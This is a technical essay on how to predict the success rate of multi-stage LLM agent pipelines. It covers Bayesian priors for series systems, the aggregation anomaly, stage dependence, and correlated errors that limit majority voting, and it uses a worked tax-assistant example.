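AUC measures only the ranking, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the predicted success rates are right. A second experiment better shows how useful the prior is. For 30 held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues used the predicted ability as a prior, then updated it task by task. Before the first task, the average error was 0.79 on the logit scale. An error that large could turn a true success rate of 69% into a prediction of 50%. Even so, with a vague prior and randomly chosen tasks, it took about 10 tasks to reach the same error. By about 40 tasks, the choice of prior made little difference.

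A prior as informative as results from 10 tasks would be valuable to a team with only 20 full runs. But the method can't handle a model or scaffold that is missing from the data, and the tax assistant runs on custom software that wouldn't be included. Ge and colleagues also excluded agents that use several language models. They warn that adding the model's ability to the scaffold's may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

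### Related rates and related outcomes

A hierarchical prior makes the stages' success rates dependent, so learning one stage's rate changes what we believe about another's. If the computation stage does worse than expected, the estimate of μ falls, and so does the estimate for the writing stage. But given the rates, the model still treats the stages' outcomes within a run as independent, so the chance that all three succeed is p₁p₂p₃.

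Outcome dependence means that success at one stage of a run changes the chance of success at another stage of the same run. For example, a blurred invoice might make both extraction and computation more likely to fail. No prior on the success rates can represent this dependence, because it is between outcomes within individual runs.

Suppose a system has two stages that an analyst knows are equally good. Either both succeed 80% of the time or both always succeed, and the analyst considers the two cases equally likely. Each stage's average success rate is 0.9, and the chance of a successful run is (0.64 + 1)/2 = 0.82, slightly above 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The extra 0.01 comes from parameter dependence and disappears once enough stage tests have shown which case is true.

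If both stages have a success rate of exactly 0.9 but fail on the same tenth of the inputs, the system succeeds 90% of the time, rather than the 81% expected if the stages failed independently. The analyst can't detect this overlap from separate stage scores, however many tests went into them.

Pooling barely changes the predicted rate, so it can't explain why the tax assistant passed only 12 of 20 full runs. An analyst who writes that a hierarchical model "accounts for dependence between stages" should say which dependence they mean.

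### Two uniform priors that contradict each other

Any prior on the stage rates also fixes a prior on their product. A uniform prior has a mean of 1/2, so k independent uniform priors imply a mean success rate of 1/2ᵏ for a series system.

| Stages | Mean success rate before any test | Prior probability that the system succeeds more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% |
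| 3 | 0.125 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.08% |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.0008% |

Wilson and Fronczyk warn that this pessimism grows with the number of components. A hierarchical prior reduces it, because one good stage then makes other good stages more likely. If three stages shared a single unknown success rate with a uniform prior, the prior mean for the whole system would be 1/4, instead of the 1/8 given by independent uniform priors.

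The trouble begins when an analyst claims to know nothing about the stages and also nothing about the system. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, gives an example with two components in series. In ten tests of the system, the first component fails once and the second never fails. Guarro updates the beliefs in three ways and plots the resulting curves, whose exact means are easy to calculate:

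| Prior | Results used | Mean success rate of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each component | 9 of 10 and 10 of 10 | 0.764 |
| Uniform on the system | 9 of 10 | 0.833 |
| System prior implied by uniform components | 9 of 10 | 0.761 |

The first mean is the product of the two updated component means, 10/12 × 11/12. The second is the usual beta-binomial posterior mean, 10/12. The third uses the system prior implied by two uniform component rates, which has density −ln θ and puts most of its weight on low values. Multiplying this density by the likelihood θ⁹(1 − θ), normalizing, and taking the mean gives 0.761.

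The same ten tests therefore give two estimates seven percentage points apart. This disagreement is called the aggregation anomaly. Simple pass rates don't have this problem, since 9/10 × 10/10 = 9/10. Replacing the uniform system prior with the one implied by the component priors removes nearly all of the disagreement.

Guarro attributes the small remaining difference in his curves to an approximation in the calculation. But an exact calculation still leaves 0.764 against 0.761, because the component record contains a fact that the system record lacks. It shows which component failed and that the other one worked. From the system record alone, there is a 1 in 21 chance that both components failed in the failed test. In that case the mean would be 10/12 × 10/12, or 0.694. Averaging over the possibilities gives

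20/21 × 0.764 + 1/21 × 0.694 = 0.761.

The gap between the uniform priors narrows with more data, though less than it appears to. With 100 tests and one failure, the two means are 0.971 and 0.980, which correspond to failure rates of 2.9% and 2.0%. One analyst would therefore expect about 50% more failures than the other, which is a serious disagreement for a rocket launch.

### Whether the anomaly is a fault in Bayesian inference

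Lloyd Philipson raised the problem in the 1990s in work on the safety of space launches. In *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation* (2008), he still calls it a "fundamental logical problem" in Bayesian inference. He says it can't be fully resolved and offers a procedure that makes the means and variances at the two levels match. His objection is somewhat intuitive, since the same evidence about the same system ought to lead to the same conclusion.

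Guarro and Yau (2009), in *On the nature and practical handling of the Bayesian aggregation anomaly*, reject this view. As Guarro summarises their argument, the two calculations start from different beliefs, so their results need not agree. Someone who considers every stage rate equally plausible can't also consider every system rate equally plausible, because the product rule connects them.

Guarro and Yau are right about the two uniform priors. Philipson's 2008 version is harder to dismiss, because it derives the system prior from the component priors and the results still differ. In Guarro's example, the results are 0.764 and 0.761, and the possible double failure accounts for the whole difference. This difference isn't a fault in the inference either, because the two analysts have different information.

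A more radical objection is that no probability distribution can express ignorance. Guarro recounts an argument by Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), who consider two quantities known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.3 and 0.5. Their product lies between 0.06 and 0.20, and nothing more is known about it, yet giving the two quantities uniform distributions makes the middle of that range look much more likely than the ends. Guarro takes the point seriously, but doubts that calculating with ranges is practical for large systems. A simpler difficulty is that if we know only that the rate for each stage of a system like the tax assistant lies between 0 and 1, we know only the same about the whole system, which doesn't help a client.

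Bier and Azaiez (1996), in *Perfect aggregation for a class of general reliability models with Bayesian updating*, study the cases in which the two levels agree exactly. For a pipeline with two stages, a short derivation gives one set of conditions:

- The log shows which stage failed in each failed run.
- The second stage has a result only for runs in which the first succeeded, and neither stage has any other tests.
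- If the second stage's prior is Beta(a, b), the first stage's prior is Beta(a + b, c) for some c.

The product then has the prior Beta(a, b + c), and the two levels stay in agreement after every run. For example, Beta(1.5, 0.5) for the first stage and Beta(1, 0.5) for the second together imply a uniform prior for the system. If the first stage fails in one of ten runs and the second stage passes the other nine, the updated means are 0.875 and 0.952. Their product is 0.833, the same mean that a uniform system prior gives after nine passes in ten runs. If the one failure is in the second stage instead, the means are 0.958 and 0.870, and their product is again 0.833.

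The tax assistant can't meet the second condition because its stages are tested separately. Its builders shouldn't want to meet it anyway, since the stage tests contain information that the full-run totals lack. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes exact agreement as extremely unlikely in general. It treats component-level analysis as more accurate but more work, and derives limits on the error caused by working only at the system level. Those limits are never more than twice the actual error, so an analyst can use them to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

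With a joint likelihood, the analyst sets priors only for the stages, which avoids contradictory priors for the stages and the system. The analyst still has to decide whether those priors should be neutral about the stages or about the whole system.

### Starting from a prior for the whole

Launch engineers often know more about the reliability of a whole vehicle than about that of its parts. Guarro considers it easy to defend a failure rate of 1% to 10% for a typical medium or heavy US launch vehicle, but much harder to give a range for a single valve or circuit board. Component handbooks mostly describe gentler conditions than a launch, so engineers have to scale the figures up. In the past, this approach gave failure rates that were too low by a factor of ten or more. Some analysts now begin with a prior for the vehicle and split it among the parts, as in the safety analyses Guarro cites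 for NASA's New Horizons and Mars Science Laboratory missions.

Many sets of stage priors can produce the same system prior, so the split needs a further assumption. Guarro and Yau assume that two components have the same average failure rate. For a pipeline of k stages, the following prior treats all the stages alike and makes the prior for the whole exactly uniform:

−ln pᵢ ~ Gamma(1/k, 1), independently for each stage.

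The gamma distribution covers the positive numbers, and its two parameters here are its shape and rate. It works because the logarithm turns the product of the stage rates into a sum:

−ln θ = (−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln pₖ).

Independent gamma variables with the same rate add up to another gamma variable, whose shape is the sum of their shapes. Adding k independent Gamma(1/k, 1) variables therefore gives Gamma(1, 1), the exponential distribution with rate 1. If −ln θ has that distribution, the probability that θ is below any value t between 0 and 1 is t, so θ is uniform.

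In *The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability*, Zoh, Wilson and colleagues (2018) propose this family of priors because it can give a series system any chosen prior from the same family. If −ln θ has a Gamma(2, 8) prior, the system's mean success rate is 0.79. The shape parameter of 2 doesn't have to be split equally among the stages. An analyst who expects about half of the failures to come from computation could give that stage a shape of 1 and the other two 0.5 each.

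In Guarro's example, with k = 2, updating the components now gives a mean of 0.835, compared with 0.833 from the uniform system prior, so the seven-point disagreement has shrunk to 0.2 points. However, the prior is now optimistic about the stages. With three stages, it gives each one a 52% probability of a success rate above 0.9, compared with 10% under a uniform prior. A neutral prior on the whole system requires this optimism, because a series system works half the time only if its stages work much more often than that.

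Reese gives an approximation that keeps the convenience of beta priors. A uniform θ has a mean of 1/2, and its square has a mean of 1/3. Each of the k stages gets the beta prior whose mean and mean square are the k-th roots of these numbers. For three stages this is about Beta(1.26, 0.33), and for seven it is about Beta(1.34, 0.14).

His example is a new missile with seven components in series. Its three test flights all succeeded, and the components had between 7 and 64 tests each, with at most one failure. Using only these pass-or-fail results, the choice of prior makes a large difference:

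| Prior for each component | Mean for the missile from component tests | Mean after adding the three flights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Beta(1.34, 0.14) | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The product of the components' plain pass rates is 0.77. An analyst who chose uniform priors because they seemed cautious would have lowered the estimate by about 20 points without any evidence. Much of the difference comes from components that never failed. For one that passed all 7 of its tests, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.89 and the beta prior gives 0.98. *Quantifying Reliability Uncertainty* (Lorio, Dvorack and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar effect in an invented weapon system. How an analyst treats components with few tests and no failures could matter much more than whether the analyst uses Bayesian or classical methods.

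For the tax assistant, with 200 tests of each stage, using Beta(1.26, 0.33) priors instead of uniform ones raises the stage-based mean only from 0.776 to 0.784. The prior matters more in a pipeline with many stages and few tests of each.

Hierarchical priors need the same care, because a prior meant to be vague can favor extreme stage rates. For example, a normal prior on μ with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on the logit scale puts about a third of the probability on stage rates above 0.99 and another third on rates below 0.01. Zoh (2012), in *Using the negative log-gamma distribution for Bayesian system reliability assessment*, warns that such diffuse priors can have unintended consequences when analysts project reliability over time. A simple check is to draw μ and σ from their priors, draw the stage rates, multiply them to get a system success rate, and repeat a few thousand times.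 If the success rates look absurd for a system of this kind, the prior needs changing before the test results are added.

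## How dependence between stages changes the success rate of the whole

Multiplying the tax assistant's stage rates gives 0.787 only if the stages fail independently. Another product is right whether they do or not. The chance that all three stages succeed is always

P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given that 1 did) × P(3 succeeds, given that 1 and 2 did).

This is the chain rule of probability. Its last two factors are conditional success rates, or how often a stage succeeds when all earlier stages have succeeded. The product rule replaces these with the stages' separate success rates.

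A stage's separate rate covers every folder of invoices, including those on which an earlier stage fails. On those folders, the stage counts as successful if it would succeed given the correct input, as in a stage test. If a correct extraction in the pipeline is as easy to work with as the tester's tidy list, the assistant gets a folder right exactly when all three stages would succeed on it.

### Two stages

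Out of 1,000 folders, extraction fails on 50 and computation on 100. If the failures are unrelated, both stages fail on about 5 folders, so about 145 filings are wrong and 855 are right. If the same folders tend to fail at both stages, the failures overlap more and fewer filings are wrong.

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent stages and 1 for stages that always succeed or fail together. It equals the chance that both succeed minus p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Rearranged, this gives

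P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the square root is 0.065.

| Folders in 1,000 on which both stages fail | ρ | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.850 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.855 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.875 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.900 |

At ρ = 0.3, computation would succeed on 92% of the folders that pass extraction and 51% of those that fail it, while its success rate across all folders would stay at 0.90. The correlation can't rise above 0.69, because the two stages can't both succeed on more folders than computation does. It also can't fall below −0.08, the value at which no folder fails both stages. Compared with independence, dependence could raise the success rate of the whole by at most 4.5 percentage points or lower it by at most half a point.

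### Longer pipelines

With three or more stages, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often the whole system succeeds, even when each stage's success rate is known. Suppose stages 1 and 2 each succeed when their own fair coin lands heads, and stage 3 succeeds only when the two coins match. Every pair of stages is independent, yet all three succeed together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent. If stage 3 instead succeeds only when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three stages never all succeed together.

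Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by correlating each stage's outcome with a single yes-or-no fact: whether the run was free of errors up to that point. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the chance that the first k − 1 stages all succeed, and let qₖ be stage k's conditional success rate. Then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

For three stages, the error of the product rule is exactly

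true rate − p₁p₂p₃ = p₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + p₁q₂(q₃ − p₃).

If both of the tax assistant's correlations are 0.3, the conditional success rate is 0.921 for computation and 0.951 for writing. The two terms add 0.018 and 0.027, raising the assistant's success rate from 0.787 to 0.832.

The multipliers in each term are never above 1, so leaving them out gives a simpler limit on the product rule's error, the sum of the differences between conditional and separate rates. Here that sum is 0.051, close to the actual error of 0.045. But for a run of 20 stages with rates of 0.9, Lin and colleagues calculate that the limit passes 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. It is then useless, because no error in a probability can be larger than 1. The limit becomes this large because the last square root in the formula grows as error-free runs become rarer, from 0.33 at the second stage to 2.5 at the twentieth,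 and the multipliers that would offset this growth have been left out.

The exact equation holds for any number of stages, but its conditional rates become harder to estimate as stages are added. If each conditional rate is 0.9, only 14% of runs reach the twentieth stage without an error, so 20 full runs would provide about three observations of that stage's conditional rate. The stages' separate success rates put only loose limits on the system's success rate. If twenty stages each succeed 90% of the time, the system could succeed anywhere between 0% and 90% of the time, while the product rule gives 12%.

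The sign of the correlations matters most for the tax assistant. If no ρₖ is negative, the product rule gives the true rate or an underestimate. Positive dependence therefore can't explain why a system succeeds less often than the product rule predicts, if no later step can repair an earlier failure. Lin and colleagues detected only positive dependence in their own experiments.

### Easy and hard tasks

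Stages can be dependent even if none affects another. Suppose 80% of the tax assistant's folders are simple, and the other 20% mix several currencies and tax rates. Suppose also that the stages fail independently within each group.

| | Simple folders | Complicated folders | All folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Computation | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Writing | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
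| All three stages | 0.941 | 0.333 | 0.819 |

The assistant succeeds on 81.9% of folders, about three points more than the product rule predicts, even though each stage's overall success rate is unchanged. Simple folders make up 80% of the total but 89% of those that reach the writing stage without an error, so writing succeeds on 94.6% of those folders, compared with 92% of all folders.

A team that can sort its test folders by difficulty can multiply the stage success rates within each group and then average across groups, as in the earlier calculation for the three clinics. This corrects only for differences the team has recorded. If the folders that are hardest at the extraction stage are the easiest at the computation stage, the dependence is negative and the product rule gives a slightly high estimate.

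Repeated attempts at the same task show how much difficulty can vary. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the retail tasks of the benchmark τ-bench. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance, it would pass all eight only about 2% of the time. A series system of eight such attempts would therefore succeed about 13 times as often as the product rule predicts.

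### Correlated errors and falling success rates

Khanal and colleagues wrongly conclude that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. Their upper limit on success falls as the correlation rises, and it is too low for the earlier example of two stages that fail on the same tenth of the inputs. That system succeeds 90% of the time, but their formula allows at most 75%. They are right that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more from run to run. However, this produces more runs with no failures as well as more runs with several, and a series system succeeds whenever no step fails.

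They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and found that success often fell faster with task length than a constant error rate would imply. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, where they had expected 33%. Lower success rates at individual steps in longer tasks would explain this more simply, without any correlation between steps. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The first subtask has no earlier outcome to be correlated with, so its success rate must have fallen.

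In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) calculate that a list of ten items, each right 90% of the time, will be entirely right only 35% of the time if the errors are independent. They warn that this assumption fails for language models, and that the true figure could be lower if one wrong assumption spoils everything after it, or higher if one correct step settles many later items.

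The first half of that warning needs a qualification. If every error comes from an initial misreading that spoils all ten items together, and each item is right 90% of the time overall, then the whole list is also right 90% of the time, not 35%. Such a cascade makes the list less reliable than the formula predicts only if the 90% came from tests that left out the initial misreading. The problem is then that the measured item rates were too high for the pipeline, which is separate from dependence.

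### How low dependence can take the tax assistant

In 1,000 folders, the tax assistant's three stages fail 50, 100 and 80 times. If no two failures fall on the same folder, 230 filings are wrong and the assistant's success rate is 0.77. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the 100 folders where computation fails, and the success rate is 0.90. With these stage rates fixed, the success rate stays between 0.77 and 0.90 however the stages depend on each other. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 0.787. This is close to the lower limit because independent failures rarely fall on the same folder.

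A true success rate of 0.60 would mean 400 wrong filings in 1,000, which is 170 more than all the stage failures combined. Dependence between stages can't produce those extra 170. Random error in the stage tests is also unlikely to explain them, because the lower limit of 0.77 has a standard error of only about 3 points.

However, 12 passes in 20 full runs don't prove that the true rate is 0.60. At a true rate of 0.77, the assistant would pass 12 or fewer runs about 7% of the time, compared with 4.6% at 0.787. If the stage tests were also somewhat lucky and the lower limit is 0.71, the chance at that limit is about 20%. The result could therefore still come from negative dependence combined with an unlucky sample.

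Positive dependence makes the shortfall harder to explain. With the mixture of simple and complicated folders, the assistant's success rate is 0.819 and the chance of 12 or fewer passes is only 1.8%. A team that suspects that its shared language model causes correlated failures therefore has more reason to check whether the stage rates hold inside the pipeline.

### Stages that back each other up

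The effect reverses when the system needs only one of several parts to succeed. Suppose two checkers read each finished filing, and each misses 10% of the errors. An error gets through only if both miss it, which happens 1% of the time if their misses are independent. The two-stage formula works for failures as well as successes, so with ρ = 0.3 the chance that both miss an error rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%.

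| Correlation | Two stages in series: at least one fails | Two checkers: both miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The same correlation lowers the series system's failure rate by about a seventh and nearly quadruples the checkers' failure rate. Assuming independence therefore slightly overestimates failures in the series system but greatly underestimates them for the checkers.

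Adding more checkers or taking a majority vote helps less than the independent calculation suggests. For N samples that are each correct with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If N sampled votes are independent, the variance of the share that are correct shrinks towards zero as N grows. If every pair of votes has the same positive correlation ρ, that variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ, where p is the probability that a single vote is correct. At ρ = 0.4, the share correct among 13 votes has about the same variance as it would among two independent votes.

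Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain the limit of majority voting in terms of task difficulty. If each task has its own error rate, a majority vote over many answers gets every task with a rate below one half right and the others wrong. For a model with an average error rate of 5%, voting removes nearly all the errors if the model fails 5% of the time on every task, but none if it always fails on the same 5% of tasks.

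### The Six Sigma Agent's error rate

*The Six Sigma Agent*, cited earlier for its use of the product rule, relies heavily on errors being independent. The system divides a task into small actions, runs each action several times with inexpensive models, and picks an answer from the largest group of matching outputs. If each sample is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five samples is wrong 0.12% of the time.

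With 13 samples, the paper reports 3.4 wrong actions per million, 14,700 times fewer than with a single sample. An appendix derives this figure from the binomial formula, but the formula gives about 1 per million for 13 samples, and 3.4 is the threshold itself. Because the formula assumes independence, the result can't serve as evidence for it. At 3.4 per million, a direct test would produce about one failure in every 300,000 actions.

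The same paper reports that errors have a correlation of 0.42 across samples from one model, 0.18 with more random sampling, and about 0.08 across model families. The effect of a correlation depends on how the error rate varies between tasks. All the figures below use an average error rate of 5% and 13 samples per action, and count an action as wrong when most of its samples are wrong.

| Pattern of errors | Correlation | Wrong actions per million |
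|---|---|---|
| Same error rate on every task | 0 | 1 |
| No errors on 60% of tasks, 12.6% on the rest | 0.08 | 170 |
| Error rates follow a beta distribution | 0.08 | 1,900 |
| All samples share one outcome on 8% of tasks | 0.08 | 4,000 |

The last row uses the formula that *The Six Sigma Agent* gives for correlated errors, (1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent samples) + ρp. The second row is the most favourable pattern possible if each task has its own error rate, and its error rate is still 50 times the standard. At the one-model correlation of 0.42, the paper's formula gives 21,000 errors per million. A single sample is wrong 50,000 times per million, so voting would still reduce errors by a factor of 2 to 300 across these patterns, rather than 14,700.

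The paper instead concludes that the system can tolerate a correlation ρ of about 0.99, apparently because of an algebra error. Solving the paper's formula for ρ gives a maximum of about 0.00005 with 13 samples. The printed expression is the solution for 1 − ρ, the share of cases in which the samples must be independent.

These calculations assume that the wrong samples agree. If they give different wrong answers, the correct answer can still win with fewer than half the votes, and *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that wrong answers usually differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Open-ended tasks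 offer more ways to be wrong, so wrong answers could agree less often on them.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately had produced programs with overlapping faults. This time coding agents wrote the programs, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected under independence. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three using majority vote failed 131 times. Voting therefore reduced failures about threefold, whereas independent failures would have meant a reduction of several hundred times, to less than one failure per group.

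In some systems, voting works much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with a vote on every step. The steps are small and have known correct answers, so the team could measure the error rate on a random subset before paying for the whole run. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes two models that had no joint failures, although about three would be expected if they failed independently. But the first model failed on only one of the seven substances tested, and the second on only three. Even if those substances had been drawn at random, the models would have had no failing substance in common four times out of seven.

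## Measured dependence when the stages share one model

The tax assistant's three stages all call one language model, but that doesn't by itself make their failures dependent. Once the input texts of two separate calls are fixed, the model samples each output independently. Apart from causes such as a server outage, any dependence must come from what the input texts have in common.

A blurred invoice is an example of shared task difficulty, because it would make errors more likely at more than one stage for almost any model. A shared knowledge gap is specific to the model. A model that lacks information on how a state taxes delivery charges may both extract the wrong lines and compute the wrong tax, while another model would get both right. Shared context means that a later call receives text from earlier ones, such as the model's previous answers, and this text changes the chance of an error.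 Using another model for one stage can remove a knowledge gap, but a blurred invoice would still be hard to read. Starting each call with a clean conversation removes only the shared context.

### Unrelated questions in one conversation

Lin and colleagues ran an experiment that almost isolates the effect of shared context. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or TriviaQA (trivia questions). The model answered each chain either in one conversation or with a fresh conversation for every question. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains.

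| Condition | Share of questions right | All four right: product rule | All four right: observed | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one conversation | 0.782 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K, separate conversations | 0.792 | 0.392 | 0.380 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA, one conversation | 0.740 | about 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA, separate conversations | 0.730 | about 0.28 | 0.287 | 0.019 |

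In three conditions, the correlation is close to zero and the product rule is off by little more than a percentage point. In the fourth condition (mathematics in one conversation), the model got whole chains right nearly five percentage points more often than the product rule predicts.

The evidence for that exception is weak. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.023 to 0.159, and four such tests would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time even if every true correlation were zero. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the model may reuse reasoning from one mathematics problem in the next.

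Because one model answered everything, the near-zero results show that sharing a model does not make failures coincide when the inputs have nothing in common. The stages of a pipeline, however, work on the same folder, and each uses the previous stage's output. Lin and colleagues deliberately removed both links, and they describe their correlations as a lower limit for interactive agents.

The experiment also shows the risk of multiplying a model's stated confidences instead of measured pass rates. For the mathematics chains in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, twice the observed success rate. Overconfidence on individual questions raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence lowered it by only 0.048.

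### Household tasks in ALFWorld

Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld to study a setting in which steps do build on each other. ALFWorld is a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands and reading what happens. Their first agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B and made 512 attempts, called episodes, at 134 different games, with at most 50 steps per episode. The benchmark includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal from any position, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number.

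| Step reached | No incorrect step so far: product rule | No incorrect step so far: observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

A small difference in the success rate per step compounds into this gap. The product rule's figure at step 20 corresponds to an average success rate of 96.5% per step, and the observed figure corresponds to 97.7%. The higher rate is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded.

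Neither column gives the agent's task completion rate, which was 51.4%. The step-50 figure seems to cover only episodes that were still running at the limit. About 249 episodes failed, and the reported rates imply that about 181 of these contained an incorrect step and 68 did not. Those 68 are a proportion of 0.27, in line with the table. An agent can therefore fail without taking an incorrect step, because a step that makes no progress still counts as correct. Even a perfect model of the dependence between these steps would not predict task success.

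### Error propagation or difficult games

Some games are harder than others, and that alone makes steps look dependent, as it did with the tax assistant's simple and complicated folders.

Lin and colleagues dealt with this by repeating each game. The agent chose its commands with some randomness, so its roughly 3.8 attempts per game took different courses. The correlation between attempts at the same game can't come from differences in difficulty between games or from a fixed gap in the model's knowledge, since the game and the model were the same each time. That leaves the effect of the agent's own earlier choices, which is the propagation they wanted to measure.

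The correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point was 0.079 with all games pooled and 0.035 within games. More than half of the apparent dependence therefore seems to come from differences between games. The comparison at steps 20 and 50 also pools the games, so propagation explains only part of the gap there.

The definition of a correct step affects the result much more than the choice of model does. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other definitions and with a second agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B. This agent completed 416 episodes and finished 31.7% of its tasks.

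| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation within games (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation within games (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| it does not move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the environment allows the command | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

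The values in the bottom row are plausibly large because an agent that has lost its way takes many consecutive fruitless steps, and the strict definition marks each of them wrong. Under the lenient definition, about 96% of steps are correct, which leaves few errors for measuring a correlation. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results under every definition instead of choosing one.

For a series system, a step should count as incorrect only if it makes the whole run fail. The lenient definition comes fairly close, since only 10% of Qwen's episodes and 8% of Llama's succeeded after at least one incorrect step. The strict definition probably fits worse, since an agent can look in an empty cupboard and still finish the chore. The lenient definition therefore suits the product rule best, and it also gives the weakest dependence, with an interval for Llama that includes zero.

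The Llama figures are also less reliable because some episodes were lost, and these may have been unusual. The software abandoned a whole batch of 32 episodes whenever the planner took more than two minutes over one position, which happened in 3 of 16 batches.

### Asking the same question more than once

Researchers have measured shared difficulty and shared knowledge gaps much more thoroughly by asking the same question in many separate calls. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The 529 questions were about quantities that people can only estimate, and each answer's error was the number of powers of ten between it and the correct value.

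The errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.906 when both answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. On questions from a school science competition, the correlations were 0.887 and 0.557. Because errors from the same model are so highly correlated, 30 answers from one model carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging them reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

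Fortuna and Bertalanič then removed the average error for each question and run. The remaining errors had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, depending on the model. Calls with the same question and prompt were therefore practically independent, as one would expect from separate draws. When they removed only the average for each question, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because different runs had used different versions of the instructions and all calls in a run erred in the same direction. Instructions shared by several stages could link their failures in the same way.

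The drop from 0.906 to 0.591 shows how much of the dependence is peculiar to one model, including its knowledge gaps and habits. The remaining 0.591 is harder to interpret because some questions may be difficult for any model, but different models also learn from similar text and may lack the same facts. Wrong entries in the answer key would have the same effect, but they are not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the error common to all models by only about 5%.

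Correlation is also high for judgements with two possible answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation between one model's repeated judgements of whether the same response was correct. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Even at 0.50, any number of repeated judgements gives no more information than two independent ones. If the tax assistant checked each filing by asking its own model several times, the later checks would add little.

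The same work tested whether a model can identify difficult items. Adjusting for the models' own difficulty ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variation, and usually less than 15%, so a model's ratings are not a reliable way for a team to sort its folders by difficulty.

The best evidence on similar mistakes by different models comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Every model tends to give certain wrong answers, so they subtracted the agreement expected from the two models' error rates and the other 36 models' answers. On the resulting scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. Pairs that produced the most similar text on unrelated prompts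 averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086.

That adjustment removes much of the shared task difficulty, so the remainder more closely measures the models' shared knowledge gaps and habits. This remainder is modest, and choosing a dissimilar model roughly halves it. Agreement before the adjustment is far higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also finds that more accurate models agree more in their errors. A different supplier is therefore weak evidence that a second model will fail on different folders.

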